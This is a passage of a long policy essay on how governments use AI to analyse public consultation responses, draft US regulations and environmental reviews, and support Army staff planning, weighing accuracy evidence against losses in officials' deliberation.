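| Disability benefits | 87,738 answers | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Scottish reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers, and the reviewers of the benefits consultation did so for 73%. In both evaluations, the reviewers saw the tool's themes first and changed them only if they disagreed. That alone will make the tool appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other, as it does here. For example, if two reviewers each changed a fifth of the answers, picked at random, each would agree with the tool on 80% of answers, but they would agree with each other on only about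 64%.

The Department for Transport's tool had an F1 score of 0.75 when analysts labelled the answers without seeing the tool's labels, and 0.93 when they corrected the tool's labels. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the tool's labels first may not explain the whole gap. But it may have influenced the analysts, since the puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's study tended to accept whatever answer the chatbot gave.

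The benefits evaluation compared reviewers with each other in one phase and produced the tool's 0.82 in a later one. Between the two, experts also gave feedback on the themes. A separate test on answers from a campaign website suggests that scores can change a lot between phases. In the first phase, the tool scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second, it scored 0.86 against one reviewer.

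The most widely noticed Water Commission figures need similar care. Think Digital Partners (2025) reported that Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time. But the government's own announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, says the tool agreed with "one or both" of the teams 83% of the time, which is easier than agreeing with a particular one. If agreement means choosing identical themes, the tool can match both teams only where they match each other, so at most 55% of the time. Its average agreement with a single team is then at most (83 + 55)/2 = 69%. That may still be better than 55%, and the F1 scores point the same way, but the lead would be at most 14 percentage points, half the gap between the reported figures.

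DSIT describes an early test that may be the fairest comparison of AI and human labelling. Two policy advisers labelled 600 answers each, and a senior adviser decided on the correct labels. The advisers matched the senior adviser's themes 70% to 73% of the time, and the AI matched them 62% of the time. The advisers also made 29 procedural errors in 1,200 responses, such as skipping one, and the AI made none. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so it is reasonable to assume that software can now sort answers about as well as an official. People disagree about labels too often for anyone to treat the old manual counts as the truth.

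The evaluators argue that ministers care more about which themes come first than about exact counts, and most themes moved by about one place or less when people corrected the tool. But a move of one place can change which theme comes first. On one Scottish question, Consult found the most common theme in 318 answers and the second in 277. After the reviewers' corrections, the counts were 250 and 329, so the two themes changed places.

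Consult's clearest weakness in Scotland was in identifying points outside the agreed themes. Both the tool and the reviewers could label such answers "Other". The reviewers used the label 793 times and the tool used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' 793 labels were mistakes or a catch-all for general hostility to the proposal. But a person who reads an answer that fits none of the themes has probably learned something, and the tool usually did not flag these answers. The gap may have narrowed since, because reviewers of the benefits consultation found no suitable theme for only 4.5% of answers.

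### Twenty-two hours for fifty thousand responses

Consult sorted the Water Commission's responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The £240 covers only the fee for running OpenAI's model, the developers told the research foundation Nesta, and excludes the cost of building the tool and paying the experts.

In Scotland the median time to check one answer was 23 seconds. At that pace, the experts could have checked about 3,400 answers in 22 hours. One check for each of the Commission's 50,114 responses would have taken about 320 hours, and more if people answered several questions, so the experts cannot have looked at every response. The government's announcement did not explain what the 22 hours covered. They were probably spent on a sample, since the Independent Water Commission (2025) describes comparing the tool with human reviewers on a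 sample of responses.

The Commission may still have lost little. About 96% of the responses came through campaigns, including 970 that followed a single template, and there is little to learn from reading the same letter repeatedly. Only 1,605 people used the official online form. Water companies, regulators and charities sent long submissions in their own format, and the Commission's policy experts read these individually, so they still did much of the reading from which they had most to learn. Any loss was in the free-text answers from members of the public, some of whom will have described a particular river or bill.

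None of the evaluators measured what officials knew afterwards. The Scottish reviewers said the tool had saved them "a heck of a lot of time" and let them concentrate on what the responses meant for policy. But six of them had also divided up the answers and gone through every one. They took longer over longer answers, which suggests that they did read them. Their confidence that they understood the public's views might have come from the tool, from the reading or from both.

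Departments now plan to do less of the reading. In *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the government announced in May 2025 that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response. The Department for Transport has made it optional to check how its tool assigns themes, and wants officials to spend their time reviewing the list of themes and later reading responses to find quotations for the report. In 2026 the Incubator for AI was testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a broader release in 2027.

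A department could test what it loses when software reads the answers, much as a company could test what it loses with AI-written plans. Some officials would read a few hundred answers, some would use only the dashboard, and some would get a contractor's report, as many do now. A month later, all of them would answer questions about the main objections.

Reading a sample is cheap. The Department for Transport gives officials a calculator for how many answers to read if they want to be about 95% sure of missing no main theme. In the simplest version of such a calculation, a theme appears in a share *s* of the answers and an official reads *n* of them at random. The chance of meeting the theme at least once is

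1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

An official who reads 59 randomly chosen answers has a 95% chance of seeing a theme that appears in 5% of all answers. For a theme that appears in 1%, the official would need to read 299. The department's users took an average of 160 minutes per 100 answers to review themes carefully, so 299 answers would take one official about eight hours. Officials could also list the themes they find before they look at the AI's list. On one rail consultation, officials did roughly this, identifying themes by hand and then using the tool only to cross-check them.

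### The local plan pilots of 2026

Local councils consult residents and developers about where to build. The planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire worked with the University of Liverpool on a tool called PlanAI, which sorts comments by policy and summarises them. In an early trial, it took 16 minutes to summarise three consultations that had taken 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a blog post from the housing ministry. The ministry then paid for five more planning authorities to try it.

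The reported time savings of around 90% apply to only one part of the process. MHCLG Digital acknowledges in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) that some authorities needed two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and rerun the tool until the output was usable. Planners in Greenwich found that the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies. Some thematic reports did not at first distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few.

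Greenwich had received 3,000 comments from 600 people and had three months to process them and revise its plan. At the Scottish reviewers' median pace, one planner could read 3,000 comments in about 19 hours. Comments on a local plan may well be longer, and summarising them takes more time than reading them. Even so, a council could have AI summarise a consultation of this size and still ask its planners to read every comment, which might take less time than the formatting.

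The Cambridge planners also tried letting people check the summaries of their own comments, which manual analysis rarely offers. When someone submits a comment online, the tool shows them a summary that they can correct before it goes to the council. Because they know best what the comment means, this probably catches errors that a hurried official would miss, but it does nothing to inform the official. About 5% of respondents to a recent Cambridge consultation chose to keep their comments out of the AI summary, and planners analysed those by hand.

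### Whether people want an official to read their answer

Nesta held 18 workshops, each about three and a half hours long, to ask 144 members of the public about Consult. Participants watched videos about the tool and discussed its benefits and risks before giving their views. Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) records that 60% felt positive about its use and 18% negative, but only 45% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight, and some wanted people to check a larger sample for more important decisions. Participants also wanted reassurance that staff would keep the skills to oversee the tool, though staff would need more than those skills to know what people had written in the current consultation.

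Some 43% of participants were dissatisfied with the old process, and many doubted that officials would genuinely consider the public's views. One suggested that the point of new technology was to "rethink the system". Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* also reports that people worried about longer-term effects on democracy, including that fewer people, or a less varied group, might respond once they knew that AI was reading the responses. Nobody yet has figures on this effect, though the Cambridge opt-out rate suggests that a small minority of those who do respond object to AI reading their responses.

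In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali make an objection that would hold even if the tool were perfectly accurate. They argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, not only for the decisions they produce, so automating those parts destroys something even when the decisions are just as good. They would keep language models well away from formal democratic decision-making, but are more hopeful about using them in the informal public sphere, where people find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

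Being read by an official may be one of these parts. In the benefits consultation, a campaign website asked people what losing a disability payment would do to their lives. Someone who answers that question may want a person in government to know, and accurately filing the answer under "financial hardship" doesn't achieve this. But a contractor's temporary worker who spends 20 seconds on the answer gives them little recognition either. The objection is strongest where officials used to read the responses themselves and respondents stand to lose a great deal.

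### Submissions that AI wrote

Members of the public can use AI too. The Consultation Institute reports that campaigns now use it to produce hundreds of near-identical submissions that give a false appearance of broad support. It warns that when AI then summarises these submissions, the picture of public opinion may be "doubly distorted". The Institute sells training in how to run consultations and gives no count of such campaigns, so it is hard to know how common they are.

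A modest number of generated answers could change the ranking when departments rank themes by frequency. On the Scottish question discussed above, the reviewers found the third most common theme in 142 answers and the fourth in 74. Another 69 answers mentioning the fourth would have moved it into third place. A campaigner could generate these in minutes, each in a different style, so that officials could not set them aside as copies the way the Water Commission did with its template letters. Freeguard also expects that people who know AI is reading their answers may write to suit it, as website owners write to suit search engines. More than three quarters of Nesta's participants were still worried about manipulation after hearing how the developers planned to prevent it.

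Officials can protect themselves by giving less weight to the counts of responses. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the counts never measured public opinion as a whole, and the Department for Transport already advises in its guidance against treating them as exact percentages. A new argument or a fact about a local river, if true, is just as useful when the person had help writing it. But somebody has to read the responses to find the arguments and check the facts, and this is harder when there are many fluent submissions.

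AI-written submissions can also affect the people who send them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a strong objection can skip deciding what they object to and why, which they would have to do if they wrote to the government in their own words. But people who struggle with written English may only be able to take part with a chatbot's help. Nesta's participants suggested that AI could translate responses and accept handwriting or recorded speech.

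### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people deliberate with each other. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published an experiment in *Science* with a system that helps a small group find a statement on a political question that all its members can endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can produce agreement.

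Each member first writes an opinion in private, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated election to select the draft with the broadest support. The members then criticise the winning draft, the model writes new versions in response, and the members choose between them.

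The experiments involved 5,734 people. In the main comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The revised statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

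A preference of 56 to 44 is a narrow win, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group can agree on something false, and it doesn't keep a discussion on topic. Its designers acknowledged both limitations. Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, raised two other concerns in *The Guardian*. A minority may be too small to influence the group's statement but suffer most from the result. Participants also don't get to explain their feelings to each other, which often helps people in mediation sympathise with the other side.

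The design still leaves people more of the thinking than Consult does. Every participant has to form an opinion, read a statement that tries to include others, and work out what is wrong with it. The software does the drafting that a human mediator would otherwise do for the group. But participants deal only with the machine's statements and never talk to one another, so they may learn what the group can accept without learning why others disagree. Tessler and colleagues measured whether people's views converged, but not whether they could explain the opposing case.

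Other tools let people respond to each other's words. Freeguard recommends pol.is, which Taiwan has used alongside in-person meetings and Britain's Policy Lab has also tried. Participants vote on short statements written by others, and the software identifies groups of people with similar views and the statements that most groups support. In 2025 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to propose ideas for their area, and Google's Jigsaw unit supplied AI to summarise the results. Nearly 8,000 people cast more than a million votes. A consultation like this reaches far more people than a facilitated meeting could, but each participant may only click "agree" or "disagree".

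In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, including some of the same DeepMind researchers, trained language models to stand in for individual people in this kind of search for consensus, and found it feasible. A department could use such stand-ins to try out a proposal before it consults anyone. If it used them in place of a consultation, it might get much the same group statement, but the people represented would not have heard any arguments or had a chance to change their minds.

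## United States rules and environmental reviews drafted with AI

In the United States, a federal agency can in principle lose in court if it has not thought properly about a decision. Two laws require officials to study a decision and write down their reasons before they make it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 covers most regulations, and the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, covers federal projects and permits. When Congress passed these laws, someone had to do a good deal of thinking to produce hundreds of pages of reasons, even if that person was a contractor.

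### The duty to hear and to answer

Federal agencies usually make regulations through a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency drafts a proposed rule and a preamble that explains it. If the rule is important, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft. The agency then publishes it, and anyone may comment. Officials consider the comments, change the rule if they see reason to, and publish the final version with a statement of its basis and purpose. If they ignore a significant comment, a court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious". A single good argument therefore carries more weight than it does in a British consultation where software sorts the responses into themes and counts them, because the agency has to answer it even if only one person made it.

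Some evidence suggests that officials listen to public comments. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) cites a survey of 52 rule-writing offices by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive change. The officials were describing their own work, and the changes may have been small, but the survey suggests that rulemaking is not purely ceremonial.

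Answering comments may also change the people who do it. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, compares it to teaching, where people often discover a gap in their understanding halfway through an explanation. Even an official who is set on a rule may start to doubt it while writing its defence. A manager can order a junior colleague to rebut a comment, but the colleague may develop qualms and say so. Aida offers this as plausible reasoning rather than a finding.

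The principle that whoever decides must have considered the evidence and arguments comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading their evidence. The Supreme Court held that, if so, they had not had the hearing the law required. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Assistants could still collect and analyse the material for the official.

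This principle proved hard to enforce. When the same dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the justices said that the Secretary, like a judge, should not have been questioned about how he had studied the record. Unless there are strong signs of bad faith, courts now review the written reasons and presume that officials did their job. *Morgan* also concerned a formal hearing. For ordinary rulemaking, Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* quotes a federal appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" of comments may breach the duty to consider them. The paper acknowledges that the limits of this rule are far from clear.

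### A law that requires study but not a result

The National Environmental Policy Act requires an agency to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency's staff describe the project and the alternatives, including doing nothing, and estimate the effects of each. They publish a draft, take comments, publish a final version and record the decision. Smaller projects need a shorter assessment, and routine ones usually need neither.

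The Act does not restrict what the agency can decide. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State argued that the Forest Service should have had a complete plan for reducing the resort's harm, including to a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action" and that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the whole herd to be lost. The Act can therefore protect deer only indirectly, if the study changes what officials know or want, or gives their opponents something to use against them.

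### Whether the study made agencies think

The political scientist Serge Taylor looked for such effects in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. Both agencies had hired biologists and other environmental specialists to write impact statements, but these specialists had little power over the engineers and foresters. Taylor found that the specialists gained influence because outsiders could read the statements, criticise them and sue. Engineers had a reason to listen when a biologist warned that a weak analysis would not survive a challenge. Outside groups in turn depended on the specialists to get information into the statements. The agencies changed projects to reduce the damage more often than they abandoned projects.

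In Taylor's account, officials became thoughtful because the law brought new people into the agency and gave others a reason to take them seriously, not merely because they had to fill in a document. If an AI system writes the impact statement, much of this effect could survive as long as the biologist stays to argue with the engineer, but not if the agency decides it no longer needs the biologist. Taylor's evidence is qualitative, though, and he had no good comparison group because Congress applied the Act to nearly every agency at once. Environmental politics were also changing in the same years and may explain part of what he saw.

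Paul Culhane and colleagues (1987) compared the forecasts in 29 impact statements with what later happened. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, but many were too vague to test properly. In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the Act, credited it with making agencies consider the environment and consult the public. The Council also found that agencies sometimes consulted people only after effectively making the decision, and that some treated the statement as an end in itself.

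### Long, slow and defensive

Critics usually complain that the Act has led agencies to protect themselves. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. The medians were three and a half years and 447 pages, because a few very long reviews raise the averages. Fewer than 1% of projects need a full impact statement, and some of the delay comes from missing funds or from developers who change their plans. In 2023 Congress limited impact statements to two years and, in most cases, 150 pages, not counting appendices.

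Lawsuits partly explain why the reviews are so long. Paul Sabin's history *Public Citizens*, quoted in AEI's *Rituals over Results*, says the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, an environmental law firm, proudly listed 77 achievements for 1971 to 1973. In about 70 of them, it had tried to block government actions or intervene in official proceedings. An agency that expects to be sued has good reason to add a chapter on every effect a judge might ask about, even if no one will use the chapter to make a decision.

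Rulemaking has the same problem. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the government revised its air quality standard for fine particles. Officials took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments, and wrote a 200-page preamble, though the law requires only a "concise general statement". Some of those pages must have recorded deliberation about how many people the particles kill, but readers cannot easily tell them from the pages that lawyers added for legal protection.

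The Supreme Court reduced the legal pressure on agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that it did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. It told courts to defer substantially to agencies on how much detail to include and how far to trace a project's effects, and held that agencies need not study separate projects elsewhere. It also held that a flawed statement alone does not justify blocking a project, unless a better one might have led the agency to refuse it.

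After *Seven County*, agencies have less reason to write for judges, so they could write shorter statements and spend the time saved on the effects that matter. But if Taylor is right, the engineer listened to the biologist partly because a judge might read the statement closely. Less demanding courts would then weaken the biologist's position, just as AI makes it easy to produce a statement that looks thorough.

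### The Department of Transportation's plan

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on records and interviews with six employees, that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting, and "We're flooding the zone." The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published. One administration official dismissed the department's claim to be leading the way as marketing. The department did not respond to ProPublica.

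If a draft takes 20 minutes, people have nearly all of the 30 days to work on it. A team that spent three weeks criticizing the draft might deliberate more than a team that spent months writing its own. But Zerzan wanted many more rules, and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. One employee at the demonstration understood that the staff would be proofreading.

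One attendee recalled the presenter saying that most of a preamble is "word salad." That is true of some of the boilerplate, but the preamble is also where an agency has to explain its choices and, in a final rule, respond to its critics. In the demonstration, he gave Gemini a topic that an audience member had suggested. Gemini produced a justification that looked like a proposed rule but, according to one employee, lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

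Objections to the quality of AI drafts soon become outdated. In AEI's *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet* (2025), a researcher gave Claude 3.5 the department's proposal on airline refunds and all the substantive comments, asked it for a final rule, and concluded that AI was not yet ready to write regulations. Part of the problem was that the government's website did not let users download the comments in bulk. Today's models are also far better than Claude 3.5. But better models do not address the worry about deliberation, because a draft with fewer errors gives its reader fewer reasons to stop and think.

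In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that the administration has since disbanded, had made a more extreme proposal to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations and save 93% of the working hours involved. Ascher and Lewis report that a person would have spent 12 minutes reviewing each proposal and a hundredth of a second on each comment. At those rates, the 700,000 comments on fine particles would have taken just under two hours, and the reviewer would have had less than four seconds for each page of the preamble. A DOGE associate also pitched a deregulation tool called SweetREX to the housing department, but Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes AI in rulemaking, says it is unclear whether anyone used it.

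Ascher and Lewis think that an agency that merely approved AI output would have abandoned its duty to deliberate. They concede that agencies may never work like this, since DOGE's former general counsel has written that human lawyers and policy experts still have to do substantial work.

### Comments and environmental reviews

More agencies use AI to read comments than to write rules. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. The Environmental Protection Agency has announced plans to sort comments with AI, with people supervising throughout. As with the British consultations, the software often replaces a contractor.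 Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories.

Sorting comments by sentiment is a poor way to meet the legal duty. An engineer may support a rail safety rule and mention in passing that the proposed brake freezes at minus 30 degrees. The tool files the comment under "support", even though it contains the one fact that should change the rule. Reading a random sample would not help much either. An official who reads 299 of 700,000 comments will probably see any common theme, but has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of seeing the engineer's comment. A language model asked to look for new facts and arguments, rather than sentiment, is much more likely to find it than an official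 with a sample, and perhaps more likely than a bored contractor.

The agency then has to check whether the model missed anything. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher (2026) advises agencies not to use AI where checking the result takes as much effort as doing the work. He is unsure whether summaries of comments pass this test, since a full check means reading every comment. An agency could run the model on an old rulemaking and compare its summary with the one officials wrote at the time. He also thinks agencies should let AI write no more than their staff have time to review properly.

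For environmental reviews, the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed PermitAI, a set of tools for searching past reviews and sorting comments on new ones. Such searches could greatly improve institutional memory. A biologist assessing a new bridge could find every earlier review of a bridge over a similar river, including forecasts nobody has read for thirty years, and check whether the forecasts came true, as Culhane's team did by hand. The danger is that people will study old papers instead of the project they are assessing, a fault that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case and called "archaeology". *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025) reports that lawyers found it hard to learn how, when and why environmental agencies were using AI.

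### Disclosure and the courts

The AI inventories that agencies publish listed 3,611 uses for 2025, but they do not show which rules agencies used AI to help write. So when the Office of Personnel Management proposed a rule to make some career officials easier to dismiss, the advocacy group Governing for Impact submitted a comment asking whether the agency had used AI on the rule, with what prompts, and how staff had checked the results. Ascher, who works at the group, argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that agencies already have to explain the assumptions behind any computer model they rely on, and that they must at least give a reasoned reply to such a request. He accepts that current law may not require them to disclose every use.

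Courts have little to review when agencies do not disclose their use of AI. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, points out in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that agencies do not acknowledge using AI on specific rules and that readers may not detect it. People who want to challenge a rule on this ground therefore cannot tell which one to challenge. The public has never known which officials, contractors or lobbyists wrote a given passage. Courts presume that officials did their job, which made this tolerable as long as agencies controlled the writing. Dooling thinks contractors had already weakened that assumption and that AI "undermines it completely".

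Former officials told Lee that courts might overturn AI-assisted rules in future. A lawsuit over cancelled National Endowment for the Humanities grants has already revealed that DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each grant involved diversity programmes. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer quoted by Government Executive, said officials could just as easily tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race.

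Courts can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", but Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which anyone has proved it, because nobody can see into an official's mind and *Morgan* discourages courts from asking officials about their thinking. Aida imagines an agency that tells its model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". If the agency keeps that prompt and a court can obtain it, the prompt would be unusually good written evidence of a closed mind. AI could then make the old principle easier to enforce than it was against the Secretary of Agriculture. But the agency has an obvious motive not to keep the prompt. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies which create no record of their exchanges with AI in effect protect their decisions from oversight.

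### Caputo and Broughel

Caputo is more hopeful about what AI could do for oversight. Since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways, judges and legislators have struggled to follow the experts' work. They could not judge whether a decision was right, so they demanded hearings, records and reasons, and these piled up until the procedure itself became hard to understand. Caputo wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand the reasons, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision and tell who is responsible for it. AI could help agencies work through masses of comments, and help courts, Congress and the public ask questions about a record they would never have time to read.

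He proposes three legal changes to go with it. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests and versions. If they updated a system in a way that effectively changed a rule, they would have to repeat the rulemaking process. Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI, instead of deferring on the basis of expertise alone.

Broughel replied in August 2026 to an essay in which Caputo makes a similar case. He thinks Caputo describes what AI would let agencies do but leaves out what officials want to do. In his view, the procedures the public sees are largely formalities and officials shape most decisions elsewhere, so AI will produce better-looking justifications for much the same decisions. He also expects AI to make public comments less useful. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, which suggested that its author had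 something at stake and probably knew the subject. Once anyone can generate one, officials may discount them all, and knowledgeable people will stop writing them. Fake comments were a problem even before language models. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

In a note published with the reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need incentives to use AI well and that legal reforms are probably necessary, but he suggests that outsiders equipped with AI could supply some of the pressure on agencies.

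The Department of Transportation is the best evidence for Broughel's argument. Its leaders had a tool that could have listed the weakest assumptions in every proposal, but the general counsel talked about speed and volume. Broughel goes too far, though, when he treats the visible process as mostly a formality. The survey of 52 offices that he cites found that comments changed rules almost everywhere, and Taylor found that the duty to write impact statements changed who had influence inside an agency. If the old process did sometimes change decisions, automating it could make them worse, rather than leaving them the same but better written.

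Taylor's study also supports Caputo's idea that outsiders can supply the pressure. A local group with a language model could now read a 3,600-page impact statement in an afternoon and find a table that contradicts the summary. In the 1970s it would have needed a sympathetic biologist and several months. But the group also needs someone who has to respond, and *Seven County* makes courts less likely to force the agency to. However good its model, the group can examine only the reasons the agency publishes. If officials decided first and had AI write the reasons afterwards, the group's model will be checking the consistency of a text that had no part in the decision.

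Caputo's file on each AI system would also show how well the agency had tested the model but not whether any official understood the rule. His idea of deferring to audited systems could cover people as well. A court might defer more readily to an agency if the official responsible for the rule had answered the strongest objections to it, without AI, at a recorded public hearing. Officials would then have a reason to learn the rule before they signed it, and judges could see whether the officials had learned it without asking them how they reached their decision.

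## Military staffs that plan with AI

A battalion commander whose orders no longer fit the situation may have only minutes to rethink them, and may be unable to reach the headquarters that wrote them. The United States Army's planning doctrine therefore values what people learn while planning as well as the plan itself. Some Army staffs have begun to use AI for much of the writing.

### How a staff plans

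The commander of a brigade, which has several thousand soldiers, relies on a staff of specialists in intelligence, operations, supply and other fields. The U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0 The Operations Process* (2019) divides their planning into seven steps. The staff receives a mission from the headquarters above and analyses it to identify the stated and implied tasks, the limits that apply and the assumptions it has to make. It then devises several courses of action, plays each one out against the enemy's likely reactions, and compares them. The commander approves one, and the staff writes the order. The battalions then plan their own part and rehearse it. Each headquarters should use only a third of the available time for its own planning, so if an operation is 72 hours away, the brigade has 24 hours and the battalions have 48.

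The U.S. Army manual quotes Eisenhower's remark about plans and planning, and calls planning "a continuous learning activity". According to the manual, few units carry out a plan exactly as they imagined it, and the test of a good plan is whether it helps people act effectively when something unforeseen happens. Commanders should therefore tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them as free as possible to decide how. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that the rest of the battalion can withdraw over it. If the enemy destroys the bridge and the radio is dead, a captain who knows the reason for the order will look for another crossing. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022), commanders describe how they picture an operation "to facilitate shared understanding and purpose".

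An AI system can explain the reason for holding the bridge in one sentence as well as an officer can. But a captain who helped plan the withdrawal might also remember a crossing upstream that the staff considered and rejected. The manual recommends that headquarters at different levels plan together where they can. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Planning Effectively* quotes General Patton, who thought that plans should be "made by the people who are going to execute them".

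Many staffs do not carry out all seven planning steps properly, so comparing AI-assisted planning with the full process does not show how it differs from what those staffs actually do. According to the foreword of *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army handbook that predates language models, trainers had watched units lose much of their ability to plan in detail over the previous decade, and units short of time often skipped steps.

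### A brigade at Fort Polk

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie describe how their brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division used AI during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff wrote three complete brigade orders, each in about 23 hours, which the captains say is much faster than most brigades manage in such exercises. They found AI useful in five parts of the work.

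| Planning function | What the AI did | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the mission | Listed tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order | Checked and interpreted the list |
| Analysing the mission | Drafted the analysis | Judged the assumptions and risks |
| Turning speech into an order | Put a transcript of their spoken plan into Army format | Devised the plan and explained it aloud |
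| Producing the other documents | Drafted timelines and tables and kept up with changes | Assessed the quality of the plan |
| Questioning the plan | Suggested awkward questions | Discussed them at a staff meeting |

The captains consider the third of these the most important. The lead planner stood at a map and talked through the operation for about 20 minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Half an hour later the staff had a first draft of the order. The officers had already done the thinking, so drafting the order was close to what Mintzberg called strategic programming. For the fifth, the brigade's executive officer asked the AI for questions such as what would happen if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, which probably added some deliberation.

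The staffs kept AI out of devising courses of action, which the planner, the operations officer and the commander did by hand at the map. People also set the commander's intent, decided whether to accept a risk and signed the order.

The captains believe that the time saved let the commander and staff understand the problem better, but they did not test anyone's understanding. They also belonged to the staff they describe and had no similar brigade without AI to compare it with. Their best evidence is indirect. The section chiefs caught errors in the AI's drafts: wrong unit names, lines on the map in reverse order, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. An officer who had lost track of the plan would probably not notice that two lines had changed places. But nobody knows how many errors the section chiefs missed, and they had presumably learned to plan before they had AI.

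Their main argument for using AI is that staffs are overloaded with clerical work. Whenever the plan changes, the staff has to update the timelines, task lists and rehearsal materials. An officer doing this by hand may occasionally discover that two convoys now need the same road at the same hour, but much of the work is copying.

When a brigade plans faster, the units below it also have more time to prepare. Suppose a staff working by hand takes 36 of the 72 hours before an operation, and AI reduces this to 23. Every battalion then has 49 hours instead of 36 to compare options and rehearse. Even if the brigade staff understood its plan slightly less well, several battalion staffs might understand theirs better. The captains do not report how their battalions used the time, so this benefit is plausible but unconfirmed.

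### Priorities that nobody has set

A brigade usually gets its main purpose from higher headquarters, which plan whole campaigns where several objectives compete for the same troops and aircraft. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, describes using language models in real campaign planning with his colleagues when he was a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan. He argues that no amount of information can settle which objective should come first, because somebody with authority has to choose. Language models readily produce plans that weight the objectives evenly and give each a neat set of tasks. Such a plan looks finished, so a commander may approve it without noticing that nobody has decided what to give up.

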